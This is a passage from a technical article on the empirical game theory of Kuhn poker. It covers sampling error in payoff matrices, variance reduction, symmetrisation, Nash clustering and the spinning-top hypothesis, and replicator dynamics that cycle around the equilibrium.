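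*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) multiplies the cells' chances of success instead of adding their chances of failure. For Kuhn poker, this reduces the hands needed per cell by about 30. Multiplying requires the cells to be independent, while adding works even if all the cells use the same deals.

Wellman and colleagues also describe a bound based on an inequality by George Bennett, which takes the variance v into account:

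m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) · (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

A variance-based bound requires far fewer hands in a low-variance cell. When Cautious meets Tight, every hand is worth +1 or −1, the variance is 1, and the requirement drops from 4,250 hands to 1,180. The bound doesn't help when estimating the whole matrix at once, because the formula then uses the largest variance of any cell. In Kuhn poker that is 4, which gives about 14,200 hands per cell, slightly more than Hoeffding's bound requires.

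### From errors in cells to errors in strategy

If every cell is within ε of its true value, an exact equilibrium of the estimated matrix is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, so neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching. The bound is 2ε because the estimate can be up to ε too high for a player's current plan and up to ε too low for a better one.

Conversely, as Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, every true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game, so an analyst who accepts all the estimate's 2ε-equilibria won't miss any true ones. Some of the accepted strategy pairs may not be true equilibria, but no player in them can gain more than 4ε by switching strategy. Their experiments on synthetic games produced accurate estimates more often than the theory predicts.

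For Kuhn poker, these guarantees are weak. Even with 13,800 hands per cell, 2ε is 1/6 of a chip, three times the first player's average loss. At that accuracy, rounding each estimate to the nearest possible payoff gives the exact value, but few other games have payoffs that fall on a grid known in advance.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, show that the 2ε rule is usually too pessimistic because most errors don't matter. How much the first player could gain by switching plans depends only on the columns the second player uses, and each column's errors count in proportion to how often the second player uses it. The errors that make the true gain larger than the estimate come from underestimating a plan the player could switch to or overestimating the plans already in use. In their 240 test runs, a bound that accounts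 for all this averaged a quarter of the size of the standard one.

To confirm an equilibrium, then, an analyst needs only the rows that the first player uses and the columns that the second player uses. In one of Kuhn's equilibria, each player uses two plans. The two rows have 64 cells each and the two columns have 27 each, with four cells in common, so the analyst needs 178 of the 1,728 cells, or about 10%.

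### What the noise does to the structure

Of the first player's 64 plans, 37 are copies of others, and each copy has the same row as its original in the exact matrix. The two rows differ in the sampled matrix because each is estimated from its own set of hands.

Trapper has one copy, and in the worked cell the two rows would have the same estimate only about 1.5% of the time. On average the estimates would differ by 0.21, which is more than the gap between neighboring possible values. The plan that bets every card has a true value of 0 against a second player who calls every bet, but the highest estimate among its eight copies will average about +0.28. An algorithm looking for the first player's best reply picks the highest estimate, so it tends to overrate plans that have many copies. Removing the copies before sampling avoids this.

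Sampling also breaks exact ties. Kuhn's scheme gives a payoff of zero in 720 of the 4,096 cells, or more than one in six. When the first player always bets and the second always calls, the estimate from 100 hands is exactly zero only if wins and losses split evenly, which happens 8% of the time. Otherwise, the sampled matrix shows one player winning on average, although the two strategies tie in the real game.

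Ties matter most at the equilibrium, where all eight surviving first-player plans score exactly −1/18 against the second player's optimal strategy. Estimates of these scores from the sampled matrix each have a standard error between 0.06 and 0.09, which is larger than the size of the score, so some plans will look clearly better than others by luck. The line of equilibria that Kuhn found depends on those ties, so the sampled matrix will almost always have a single equilibrium, whose location is determined by sampling noise.

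Wellman and colleagues call an equilibrium that exists only in the estimated game a spurious equilibrium. They counted these in 100 randomly generated auction games with three bidders and 27 combinations of strategies. They found many with 100 samples per combination, and the number fell steadily as they increased the samples to 1,000.

*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) deals with lost ties. It studies a player who learns an unknown payoff matrix from noisy results while playing against an opponent. The player's algorithm shrinks its payoff estimates toward zero by an amount that depends on how uncertain they are, so a coefficient that is truly zero never causes the player to change strategy. Rounding to the nearest sixth has a similar effect in Kuhn poker, but only after enough hands.

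### Getting more from each hand

When both players use pure strategies, averaging over the six possible deals gives the exact payoff. Playing each deal equally often gives the same average, so Czarnecki and colleagues could have made every cell exact by playing each deal 16 times, for 96 hands per cell, instead of playing 100 random hands.

Balanced dealing still helps when the players choose moves at random. Suppose both play an equilibrium in which the first player never opens with a bet. The variance of a hand is then 1.39, of which 0.22 comes from the players' choices and the rest from the cards. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, and shrinking the 95% margin of error to that size takes about 1,700 hands with random deals but about 280 with balanced deals. An analyst who knows the probabilities of the moves can avoid sampling here too, by weighting the payoff of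 each of the 30 possible plays by its probability.

Another approach is to reuse the same random deals in every cell. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes this kind of sampling, in which the analyst draws random conditions and then runs the simulator under them for many combinations of strategies. It counts the sampled conditions and the simulator runs separately, because the bottleneck is simulator runs in a game like StarCraft but data on the random conditions in auctions.

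Reusing deals makes comparisons between plans much more precise. For example, one plan differs from Trapper only in checking and folding the Jack. Against the second player from the worked cell, who always calls Trapper's bluffs, Trapper earns 1/3 of a chip less per hand than this plan. With 100 separate random hands for each plan, the estimates put the two in the wrong order about 9% of the time. With the same 100 deals for both, this can't happen, because Trapper loses one extra chip whenever the first player holds the Jack and gets the same result otherwise. Reusing deals reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of about 27.

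Using the same sampled deals for every cell also gives all copies of a plan identical payoffs again, since they make the same moves on the same deals. The sampled matrix is then the exact matrix of a game with slightly uneven deal probabilities. The drawback is that the cells also share sampling error. Out of 100 deals, the first player gets the King 33 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so one lucky set of deals makes nearly the whole matrix look better for the first player.

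Control variates correct for luck after the hands are dealt. The analyst picks a quantity that affects the result and has a known average, then adjusts each result for it. In Kuhn poker, a natural choice is whether the first player holds the higher card, which happens exactly half the time. In the worked cell, the best adjustment is to subtract 11/6 from the result when the first player has the higher card and add 11/6 otherwise. The six results become −1/6, −1/6, +1/6, −1/6, +1/6 and −5/6. The average is still −1/6, but the standard deviation falls from 1.86 to 1/3, so about 60 hands, rather than 1,900, are enough to identify the correct multiple of 1/6. In practice, an analyst would have to estimate the 11/6 from the sampled hands.

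Wellman and colleagues report that this method reduced the number of runs needed by up to half in a simulated supply-chain competition, where each run took seven hours of computing time. The method corrected for customer demand, which varied widely between runs and affected most strategies' profits. They add that similar techniques were essential for comparing poker programs of nearly equal strength.

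Hands from different cells can also be pooled. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, estimating a game from its tree is very likely to give a tighter approximation than estimating each cell separately. In Kuhn poker, the only unknowns in the tree would be the probabilities of the six deals, and every hand in the matrix helps estimate them. If Czarnecki and colleagues had used all 409,600 hands to estimate these probabilities and then calculated the cells from them, the standard error of the worked cell would have been about 0.003 instead of 0.19.

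### Choosing which cells to sample

Analysts can also save hands by sampling some cells less than others. Progressive sampling, which Wellman and colleagues survey, plays hands in rounds and stops sampling a cell once its estimate is good enough or its strategies are unlikely to form an approximate equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, this method could quickly stop sampling cells like the one where every hand is worth +1.

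*Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) treats the same task as a search problem. In each round, the analyst picks one cell and sees one noisy payoff from it, and the goal is to name a pair of mixed strategies close to equilibrium. The "infinite answers" are the continuum of mixed-strategy pairs the analyst can name. In Kuhn poker, infinitely many of these pairs are correct.

Because most errors don't matter, Lanier and colleagues simulate only cells that the equilibrium seems to use and whose payoffs are still uncertain. They predict the rest with a model trained on the cells already measured. They tested this method on two kinds of synthetic game with up to 21 strategies per player. The set of strategies grew over time, and each round's budget covered 5% of the cells. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating, as a share of the payoff range.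 In the first kind of game, it was 0.024 for their method, 0.113 for choosing cells at random, and 0.036 for simulating every cell, which took three times as many runs. The difference between their method and simulating every cell was not statistically significant.

In the second, a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, simulating every cell was better, at 0.045 against 0.082. Equilibria in that game use 12 of each player's 21 strategies, so 82% of the cells matter. Kuhn poker, where 10% can be enough, looks more like the favourable case. The progressive-sampling methods couldn't drop any cells at this budget, because their published schedule calls for 294 samples per cell.

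In those tests, one run had a standard deviation of 10% of the payoff range, so averaging four runs per cell gave a standard error of 5%. A single hand in the worked cell has a standard deviation of 47% of the range, so it takes nearly 90 hands to reach the same 5%. A Kuhn poker matrix estimated from 100 hands per cell is therefore about as accurate as theirs, relative to the payoff range. But a standard error of 5% of the range, or 0.2 chips, is larger than the first player's average loss in Kuhn poker, which is only 1.4% of the range.

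### Why researchers still sample

Sampling makes sense when there are too many deals to list. The number of hands needed under Hoeffding's formula depends on the payoff range, the desired accuracy and the number of cells, but not on the number of deals. An eight-card deck has only 56 deals, so listing them still takes far less computation than sampling. Two-player poker with ordinary five-card hands has about 4 trillion deals, but the formula still gives a sample size of only a few thousand random hands per cell.

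In other games, the simulator is too complicated for anyone to list its random events, or the strategies are neural networks. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of methods that repeatedly train a new strategy and add it to the payoff matrix, treats simulation as the normal way to fill in the matrix. The number of simulations needed grows quickly with the number of players. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four players with ten strategies each. Adding each player's tenth strategy creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations. At 1,000 simulations each, filling them in takes 3.4 million simulations, while training a new strategy takes only about 10,000. The paper's method drops the separate simulations and uses results recorded during training.

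An analyst working on such a game can't compare the estimate with the truth, but can gauge its reliability by bootstrapping. This means resampling at random from the results already collected, rebuilding the matrix, and checking how much a player could gain by deviating from the equilibrium found earlier. Wellman and colleagues did this 50 times for a small auction game with 20 samples per cell. The average possible gain was 0.24, and 95% of the values were at most 0.72. The true figure, which they could calculate because the game was simple, was 0.01. Bennett's bound was far looser, allowing payoff errors of up to 5.63.

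Kuhn poker allows the same comparison between an estimated error and the real one, with very little computation. An analyst can build a matrix from 100 hands per cell, compute its equilibrium, and then measure exactly how exploitable that equilibrium is in the true game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measures exploitability for three learning algorithms by trying all 64 pure strategies of each player against the strategies the algorithms produce. The same check works for a trained neural network, because an analyst can read off its probabilities at all twelve information sets.

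## What does the payoff matrix show about how strategies compare?

The payoff matrix pairs first-player plans only with second-player plans, so it has no cell for Cautious against Trapper. It does have a cell for Cautious against Bluffer, but the −1/3 there reflects both the quality of the plans and the disadvantage of moving first. Finding out which strategies are strong, and whether strong ones reliably beat weak ones, requires a table in which every strategy can play every other on equal terms. Building such a table is called symmetrising the game.

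### A plan for each seat

The usual method gives every player a plan for each seat. A strategy is then a pair (r, c), where r is the plan for moving first and c the plan for moving second. Two strategies play two hands, swapping seats in between, and the result is the average. If P is the original payoff matrix, the strategy (r, c) earns this much against (r′, c′):

½ · [P(r, c′) − P(r′, c)]

The second hand's payoff has a minus sign because P records the first player's winnings, and the opponent moves first in that hand. A strategy combines a plan for each seat, so 64 plans per seat give 64 × 64 = 4,096 strategies. Counting only the first player's 27 distinct plans reduces this to 27 × 64 = 1,728.

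The small matrix from the rules of the game has two first-seat strategies, Cautious and Trapper, and three second-seat strategies, Tight, Bluffer and Sceptic. Pairing one from each seat gives six strategies for playing both seats. In the table below, TB means playing Trapper when first and Bluffer when second, and the other labels work the same way. Each entry is the row strategy's winnings per hand in twelfths of a chip.

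| | CT | CB | CS | TT | TB | TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CT** | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| **CB** | +2 | 0 | +3 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| **CS** | −1 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| **TT** | 0 | +2 | −3 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| **TB** | +2 | +4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| **TS** | −1 | +1 | −4 | +3 | +5 | 0 |

TB's average payoff against CS is −1/12. When TB moves first, it plays Trapper against Sceptic and loses 1/2. When CS moves first, TB plays Bluffer against Cautious and wins 1/3.

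Each number below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above it. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, proves that any game with this property has a value of zero and that both players have the same optimal strategies. The first player's loss of 1/18 cancels out of the comparison because every strategy incurs it half the time. A mixture of two-seat strategies is optimal exactly when its first-seat and second-seat parts are both optimal in the original game. The most an opponent can win per hand from a two-seat strategy is half the sum of what the two seats could gain separately, which OpenSpiel calls exploitability.

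Kuhn, Gale and Tucker published a method for symmetrising matrix games in 1950, the year of Kuhn's poker paper. Raghavan's survey contains a construction that needs only one strategy per plan plus one extra, which *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) credits to George Dantzig. For Kuhn poker it has 27 + 64 + 1 = 92 strategies. The construction is applied after adding one chip to every payoff, so that the first player wins 17/18 on average. Two plans for the same seat then tie, while the extra strategy beats every first-seat plan and loses to every second-seat plan by one chip. At equilibrium, a player chooses a first-seat plan 18/53 of the time, a second-seat plan 18/53 and the extra strategy 17/53.

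That method works well for solving the game, but it can't rank plans because it makes all the first-seat plans tie with one another. Compact reductions can also lose accuracy. *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) examines two well-known reductions and finds that a close approximation to an equilibrium in the symmetrised game can correspond to a poor one in the original.

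### Pairing plans by number

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* used the two-seat method for games such as tic-tac-toe, where the players were programs that could take either side. For Kuhn poker it had a 64 × 64 matrix of seat-specific plans, and its analysis has 64 strategies instead of 4,096. The paper gives this formula for symmetrising a matrix:

P′(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(j, i)] / (2 · max|P|)

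Dividing by the largest payoff only rescales the results to between −1 and 1. Otherwise, the calculation is the two-seat formula, with plan i in the first seat paired with plan i in the second. The 64 strategies are therefore 64 of the 4,096 possible pairs. Which pairs are included depends on how the plans are numbered, and the paper does not explain its numbering.

A two-by-two matrix shows how much this matters:

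| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 |

If A is column 1 and B is column 2, the formula gives strategy 1 a payoff of (1 − (−1))/2 = 1 against strategy 2, the largest possible win. If the columns are listed in the opposite order, the matrix becomes [[1, 0], [0, −1]], both off-diagonal entries are 0, and the two strategies tie, even though the game is the same. Row 1 is always better in the first seat, and Column A is always better in the second. The original order therefore puts both good plans in one strategy and both bad plans in the other, while the swapped order gives each strategy one good plan and one bad one.

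Something similar may have happened with Kuhn poker, though this is an inference. Suppose a program lists the plans in the same order for both seats, so that plan i has the same pattern of passes and bets in each. The second player's optimal strategy bets the Jack a third of the time, always bets the King, and calls with the Queen a third of the time. The same weights on the 64 strategies would make the first player always open with the King, as in the k = 1 equilibrium, but that equilibrium requires the first player to call with the Queen two thirds of the time instead of one third. Under this numbering, no mixture of the 64 strategies used in both seats would be an equilibrium of Kuhn poker.

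### Skill and cycles

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Players in such a game can be ranked from best to worst. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cyclic game, and Kuhn poker has cycles too. In the table of six, CB beats CS, CS beats TB, and TB beats CB.

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed the game of skill hypothesis, which describes how the games people enjoy playing combine transitive and cyclic parts. Such games need a transitive part so that people who practise get better and start beating people who don't. They also need a variety of styles that counter one another, which produces cycles. The hypothesis is that this variety is greatest among middling players, because very strong players have few good styles to choose from and there are few ways to lose to everyone. If strength is drawn as height and the amount of cycling as width,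 the game looks like a spinning top.

The paper supports the wide middle with a theorem. In a long game, players can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are using, then deliberately win or lose according to a prearranged table, so any pattern of wins and losses among such strategies can occur. In tic-tac-toe, this holds for any pattern among 47 strategies, and in Go it gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof hardly applies to Kuhn poker, where a hand lasts two or three moves and the cards dealt determine much of the outcome.

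A game's shape affects how many opponents an AI player needs in training. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a small population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, almost all runs on real-world games reached the best strategy. In a purely cyclic game, no population was large enough. If a game is widest at the top, a learner needs a larger and more varied set of opponents as it improves, whereas in a game shaped like a spinning top it can manage with fewer.

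### Nash clustering, step by step

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* introduced Nash clustering to measure the shape of a game. The analyst finds an equilibrium of the symmetrised game, puts every strategy it uses into the first cluster, and removes those strategies. The analyst then repeats the procedure on the remaining strategies until none are left. The position of a strategy's cluster measures its strength, and the size of the cluster measures how much cycling there is at that level.

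For the six strategies above:

1. In the first seat, the equilibrium plays Cautious with probability 5/8 and Trapper with probability 3/8. In the second seat, it plays Bluffer and Sceptic half the time each, and never Tight. Choosing the two plans independently gives CB and CS weights of 5/16 each and TB and TS weights of 3/16 each. These four strategies are the first cluster.
2. Only CT and TT remain. They tie with each other, so both belong to the second cluster.

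The first cluster is better than the second only as a group. CB loses to TT, for instance, but the equilibrium mixture of the first cluster's four strategies beats both CT and TT by 1/24 of a chip per hand. The paper proves that a cluster's equilibrium always at least breaks even against every strategy that remained when the cluster was formed, including all strategies in later clusters.

Ties make the clustering ambiguous. The six-strategy game has another equilibrium that uses only CB, CS and TS, with weights 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. Removing those three leaves CT, TT and TB. TT does not lose to either of the others, so it can form a cluster alone, followed by TB and then CT. This gives clusters of sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1 instead of 4 and 2.

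When there are several equilibria, Czarnecki and colleagues always choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight as evenly as possible. This equilibrium is unique, so the result doesn't depend on the solver. They acknowledge that this choice may make the top of the shape heavier than necessary.

With exact payoffs and all 1,728 strategies, the maximum-entropy equilibrium of Kuhn poker uses every combination of the eight sensible first-seat plans and the four sensible second-seat plans, so the top cluster has 32 strategies. However, two strategies are enough for an equilibrium, with the first played with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. In the first seat, both check every card, but the first strategy calls only with the King, while the second calls with the Queen and the King. In the second seat, the first strategy plays Tight, while the second bluffs with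 the Jack and calls with the Queen.

### The result for Kuhn poker

All nine real-world games in the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues, including small versions of Go, Hex, Connect Four and a population of StarCraft II agents, showed the spinning-top shape, but Kuhn poker did not. They report that with 64 pure strategies it "seems to exhibit analogous geometry to Blotto game", and write little else about it.

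In Blotto, each player secretly divides a number of units among several fields. A player's score is the number of fields where they have more units minus the number where their opponent does. The main version in the paper has ten units and five fields, which gives about 1,000 strategies. The clusters keep growing as strength increases, so the shape is widest among the strongest strategies, where the spinning top is narrow. The paper attributes this to the fields being interchangeable. Reordering the fields doesn't change how strong a division is, and a player who favoured one order would be predictable, so the best play spreads over all the orders.

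That explanation can't apply to Kuhn poker, because a Jack is not interchangeable with a King. Something else must make the top wide, and sampling noise is an obvious candidate, since each cell averaged only 100 random hands.

One test in the paper uses a purely transitive game built from Elo ratings, the chess system that gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Without noise, every cluster in that game contains a single strategy. Adding random noise at three levels (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0) made the clusters grow significantly, so wide clusters in a sampled matrix aren't enough to conclude that the underlying game is cyclic.

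The exact payoffs imply that, after symmetrising, the typical sampling error in the published Kuhn matrix is about 0.27 times the typical true payoff. The ratio is about 0.22 in the least noisy Elo game, if the paper's 0.1 is a standard deviation. The Kuhn matrix is therefore about as noisy as a game in which noise alone was enough to produce clusters.

Noise also works in the opposite direction. A maximum-entropy equilibrium can use 32 strategies where two would be enough, but only because of exact ties, and sampling breaks those ties. So the heavy top that maximum entropy would give the exact game can't explain the shape of the sampled game.

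The first player's 37 surplus copies don't make any of the 64 strategies identical, even in the exact matrix, because each strategy has a different second-seat plan. The copies do skew the selection towards plans that open with a bet. In the game with all 4,096 pairs, they would be true duplicates and would enlarge the exact top cluster from 32 strategies to 72, though its share of all the strategies would hardly change.

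### How much of Kuhn poker is skill?

The exact payoffs allow a check that needs no sampling or choice of numbering. Each first-seat plan's score is its average winnings over all 64 second-seat plans, and each second-seat plan's score is the average amount it saves compared with other second-seat plans. A strategy's skill is half the sum of its two scores. If only skill mattered, the payoff between two strategies would equal the difference in their skill, and the game would be perfectly transitive. The rest of the payoff comes from how particular plans interact.

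| Strategies compared | Number | Share of the variance in payoffs due to skill |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, including copies | 4,096 | 67% |
| All distinct pairs | 1,728 | 62% |
| Pairs of sensible plans only | 32 | 23% |

Across all strategies, Kuhn poker is mostly a game of skill, and the skill is largely avoiding blunders such as folding a King. Among the 32 strategies that avoid them, about three quarters of the variation in payoffs comes from matchups. For example, a strategy that bluffs a lot does well against one that folds the Queen and badly against one that calls with it.

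Some drop is unavoidable because strategies selected for being good differ less in quality. But the game of skill hypothesis predicts that cycles shrink faster than skill differences as players improve, and here skill differences shrink faster. On this point, the exact game supports the paper's conclusion that Kuhn poker is not a spinning top.

Across the whole sampled matrix, noise accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in payoffs that skill doesn't explain, and the rest is real. Noise is a bigger problem among the sensible plans near the top, where the true payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.21 chips and each sampled cell has an error of about 0.14 chips. Much of the size of the strongest clusters in the published analysis may therefore be due to luck, even if good strategies do form strong cycles.

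No one has tested whether the clusters of the exact game grow towards the top, as they do in Blotto. The test would be easy, since the 1,728-strategy table follows directly from Kuhn's payoffs. Whoever runs it would have to decide how to treat ties, because the top cluster can have 2 strategies or 32 depending on that choice.

Leaving out randomised strategies may matter even more than the ties. Czarnecki and colleagues consider only pure strategies, arguing that trained neural networks tend to become almost deterministic. In Kuhn poker no pure strategy is optimal. If the list included a player who randomised in the equilibrium proportions in both seats, that player would not lose on average to anyone and could form the top cluster alone. The same is true of Blotto or any other symmetric zero-sum game, so the top is wide partly because the best player is missing from the population.

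### Later uses of the published matrix

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, used the Kuhn matrix and the other matrices from the spinning-tops paper to test an alternative to Elo ratings. Their disc rating gives each strategy two numbers, u and v, and makes strategy i's chance of beating strategy j an increasing function of uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. When all the v's equal 1, this is the ordinary Elo formula, but with other values it can represent a cycle. The researchers hid 20% of the entries in each matrix, fitted the ratings to the rest, and predicted the hidden entries. Disc ratings predicted them more accurately than Elo in most of the games, and the improvement was larger for games considered cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker.

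Better predictions on hidden cells are stronger evidence of real cycles than the cluster sizes are. Noise in a hidden cell is independent of the noise in the cells used for fitting, so no rating system can predict it. Any improvement has to come from structure that the cells share.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, used the same matrix to test a neural network that learns which strategies beat which others. They measured how often each method predicted the correct sign of a payoff, ignoring exact ties.

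| Game | Elo | Disc components | Vadori and Savani's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Go, 4 × 4 board | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| StarCraft II agents | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| Hex, 3 × 3 board | 93% | 97% | 98% |

A single rating describes Kuhn poker better than it describes Blotto and slightly worse than it describes small-board Go, which is consistent with Kuhn poker involving a good deal of skill. The high figures in the last two columns are less informative because they are computed partly on entries used for fitting. Three disc components also give each strategy six adjustable numbers, so the model uses 384 numbers to describe the 2,016 match-ups among Kuhn poker's 64 strategies.

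Vadori and Savani also show a 25-strategy sample of the Kuhn matrix that is fully cyclic, meaning that a single cycle runs through every strategy. A fully cyclic game can still have levels of skill. The six-strategy game has such a cycle (CT beats CS, which beats TS, and so on through TT, TB and CB back to CT), yet Nash clustering divides it into at least two levels. Every sample Vadori and Savani took from tic-tac-toe and Hex was also fully cyclic, and both games show the spinning-top shape, so being fully cyclic does little to set Kuhn poker apart.

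None of this later work addresses the numbering of the plans. Bertrand and colleagues, and Vadori and Savani, used the symmetrised 64-strategy game as published, so any effect the pairing had on the game carries over into their results.

*A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* and Cai and colleagues both report 690 nonzero entries in the 27 × 64 payoff matrix, but adding up the payoffs over the six deals for every pair of plans gives 1,394. Their matrix may encode the payoffs differently, so anyone repeating the cluster analysis would do better to build the matrix from the rules than to start from someone else's.

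## Do populations of players settle at the equilibrium or circle around it?

A payoff matrix shows how fixed strategies perform against each other, but players change strategies when they lose. If many people played Kuhn poker and copied the winners, the mix of strategies would keep shifting. Replicator dynamics is the standard model of this process. In it, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. Some learning algorithms follow the same equations, so the model also describes some AI agents that improve by playing each other.

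### A cycle worked out by hand

The two seats have different plans, so the model needs two populations, one per seat. Members of one population play random members of the other. If p is the share of a population that uses a certain plan, the rule is

dp/dt = p · (the plan's average winnings − the population's average winnings).

Winnings are in chips per hand, so the share of players using a plan that earns 0.1 chips more than average grows at a rate of 10% per unit of time.

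Suppose nobody in the first population ever opens with a bet, so j = k = 0 in the notation used to solve the game. They all fold the Jack to a bet and call with the King, and differ only in what they do with the Queen. A share q calls and the rest fold. In the second population, a share x bluffs with the Jack after a check. The first player's total winnings over the six deals are:

| | No bluff | Bluff |
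|---|---|---|
| **Fold the Queen** | 0 | −1 |
| **Call with the Queen** | −1 | +1 |

Averaged over both populations, the total is −q − x + 3qx, as in the general formula. Callers earn (3x − 1)/6 more per hand than folders, and bluffers earn (1 − 3q)/6 more than non-bluffers. A caller's lead over the population average is only 1 − q times the lead over folders, because the average includes the callers. The rule therefore becomes

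dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3x − 1)/6

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3q)/6.

If half of one population calls and half of the other bluffs, calling is profitable and bluffing loses money, so callers increase and bluffers decrease. Once fewer than a third bluff, folding does better than calling, so callers decrease too. When fewer than a third call, bluffing becomes profitable again and bluffers increase, which later causes callers to increase again.

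This goes on forever, because the quantity

H = ln q + 2 ln(1 − q) + ln x + 2 ln(1 − x)

never changes. The first two terms change at the rate dq/dt · (1 − 3q)/(q(1 − q)), which is (1 − 3q)(3x − 1)/6. By the same calculation, the last two change at the rate (1 − 3x)(1 − 3q)/6, which is the same number with the opposite sign. H has its maximum at the equilibrium, q = x = 1/3, and falls to minus infinity if either share approaches 0 or 1. Each lower value of H therefore traces a closed loop around the equilibrium. From the half-and-half start, both shares swing between 14% and 57%. Near the equilibrium, one lap takes 18π, or about 57, units of time.

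The averages behave better. Dividing the first equation by q(1 − q) gives

d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = (3x − 1)/6.

After a full lap, the left-hand quantity is back where it started, so 3x − 1 must average zero, which means x averages 1/3. The other equation gives the same average for q. Over a lap, the first population also loses an average of exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows the same pattern in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Play cycles, while its time average converges to the equilibrium.

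The loops close only if players update continuously. If they update in steps of length s, they overshoot at each step and spiral outwards. Close to the equilibrium, their distance from it grows by a factor of about e^(πs/9) per lap, an increase of 42% for steps of 1 and 4% for steps of 0.1. Cai and colleagues note that multiplicative weights, a widely used discrete-time version of the replicator rule, may diverge for matrix games in general.

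The loop also depends on nobody in the first population opening with a bet. Let y be the share of the second population that would call such a bet with the Queen. Without opening bets, y doesn't affect anyone's winnings, so it stays constant. Averaged over a lap, a few newcomers who open by betting the Jack would grow at the rate (1 − 3y)/6, and newcomers who open by betting the King at the rate (y − 1/3)/6. One of these groups therefore grows unless y is exactly 1/3.

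### The recurrence theorem

Replicator dynamics belongs to a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. At each information set, the player keeps a running total of what each move would have earned, weighting each situation by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead to it. The player then picks the move probabilities that maximise total payoff minus a penalty, called the regulariser, for putting too much weight on one move.

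A common penalty uses entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread. The probability of a move is then proportional to e raised to that move's running total. For the Queen, ln(q/(1 − q)) therefore equals the total for calling minus the total for folding. This difference changes at the rate (3x − 1)/6, which gives the replicator equation again.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved that the whole family can cycle in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their result is Poincaré recurrence, which roughly means that most paths return as close as you like to their starting point, infinitely often. The proof has two parts:

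- If the running totals serve as coordinates, the motion preserves volume, like the flow of an incompressible fluid. This is because a player's own probabilities at an information set do not affect how fast the totals there change. Such a flow cannot drain into a single point.
- If some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability, paths stay within a bounded region. The quantity H plays this role in the example above.

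Kuhn poker does not meet the condition in the second part, since no equilibrium calls a bet with the Jack or folds the King. But once the dominated moves are gone, only five decisions are open, and every equilibrium with k strictly between 0 and 1 uses all the remaining moves. The theorem therefore applies to the reduced game, where the entropy version gives these equations:

- dj/dt = j(1 − j)(1 − 3y)/6
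- dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3x − 1)/6
- dk/dt = k(1 − k)(y − x)/6
- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + k − 3q)/6
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3j − k)/6

They also describe populations of whole plans, provided that players' choices with different cards start out independent of each other.

Besides a version of H, the product

[j/(1 − j)] · [q/(1 − q)] · [k/(1 − k)]³

never changes. Its logarithm changes at the rate [(1 − 3y) + (3x − 1) + 3(y − x)]/6, which is zero. Along Kuhn's line of equilibria, this product rises steadily with k, so the starting mix determines which equilibrium play can circle. If every probability starts at 1/2, the product is 1, and the only matching equilibrium has k ≈ 0.60, j ≈ 0.20 and q ≈ 0.53. Near it, the motion combines two oscillations with periods of about 50 and 63 time units, so a path comes back close to its start without generally repeating itself.

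In the reduced game, the time averages still satisfy Kuhn's equilibrium conditions. Because paths stay away from 0 and 1, the last factor in each equation must average zero in the long run, so the averages satisfy x = y = 1/3, j = k/3 and q = (1 + k)/3.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for the full game. Volume preservation still holds, but the running totals can now grow without limit, and Perolat and colleagues point out that probabilities can then converge to 0 or 1. The probabilities of bad moves should fall to 0 in this way. For example, the share of the population that calls with the Jack keeps falling as long as opponents keep betting. Play should then drift towards the cycles of the reduced game, although the theorem does not prove this. The instability also appears in a three-player version of the game, where *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) finds no asymptotically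 stable equilibrium.

### Populations of move sequences

A population model of the full game must track the shares of 27 strategies for the first seat and 64 for the second, so researchers would prefer to track the sequences of moves that Koller and Pfeffer used to avoid the full matrix. Each player has 13 sequences, such as "Queen, check, call", counting the empty sequence before any move.

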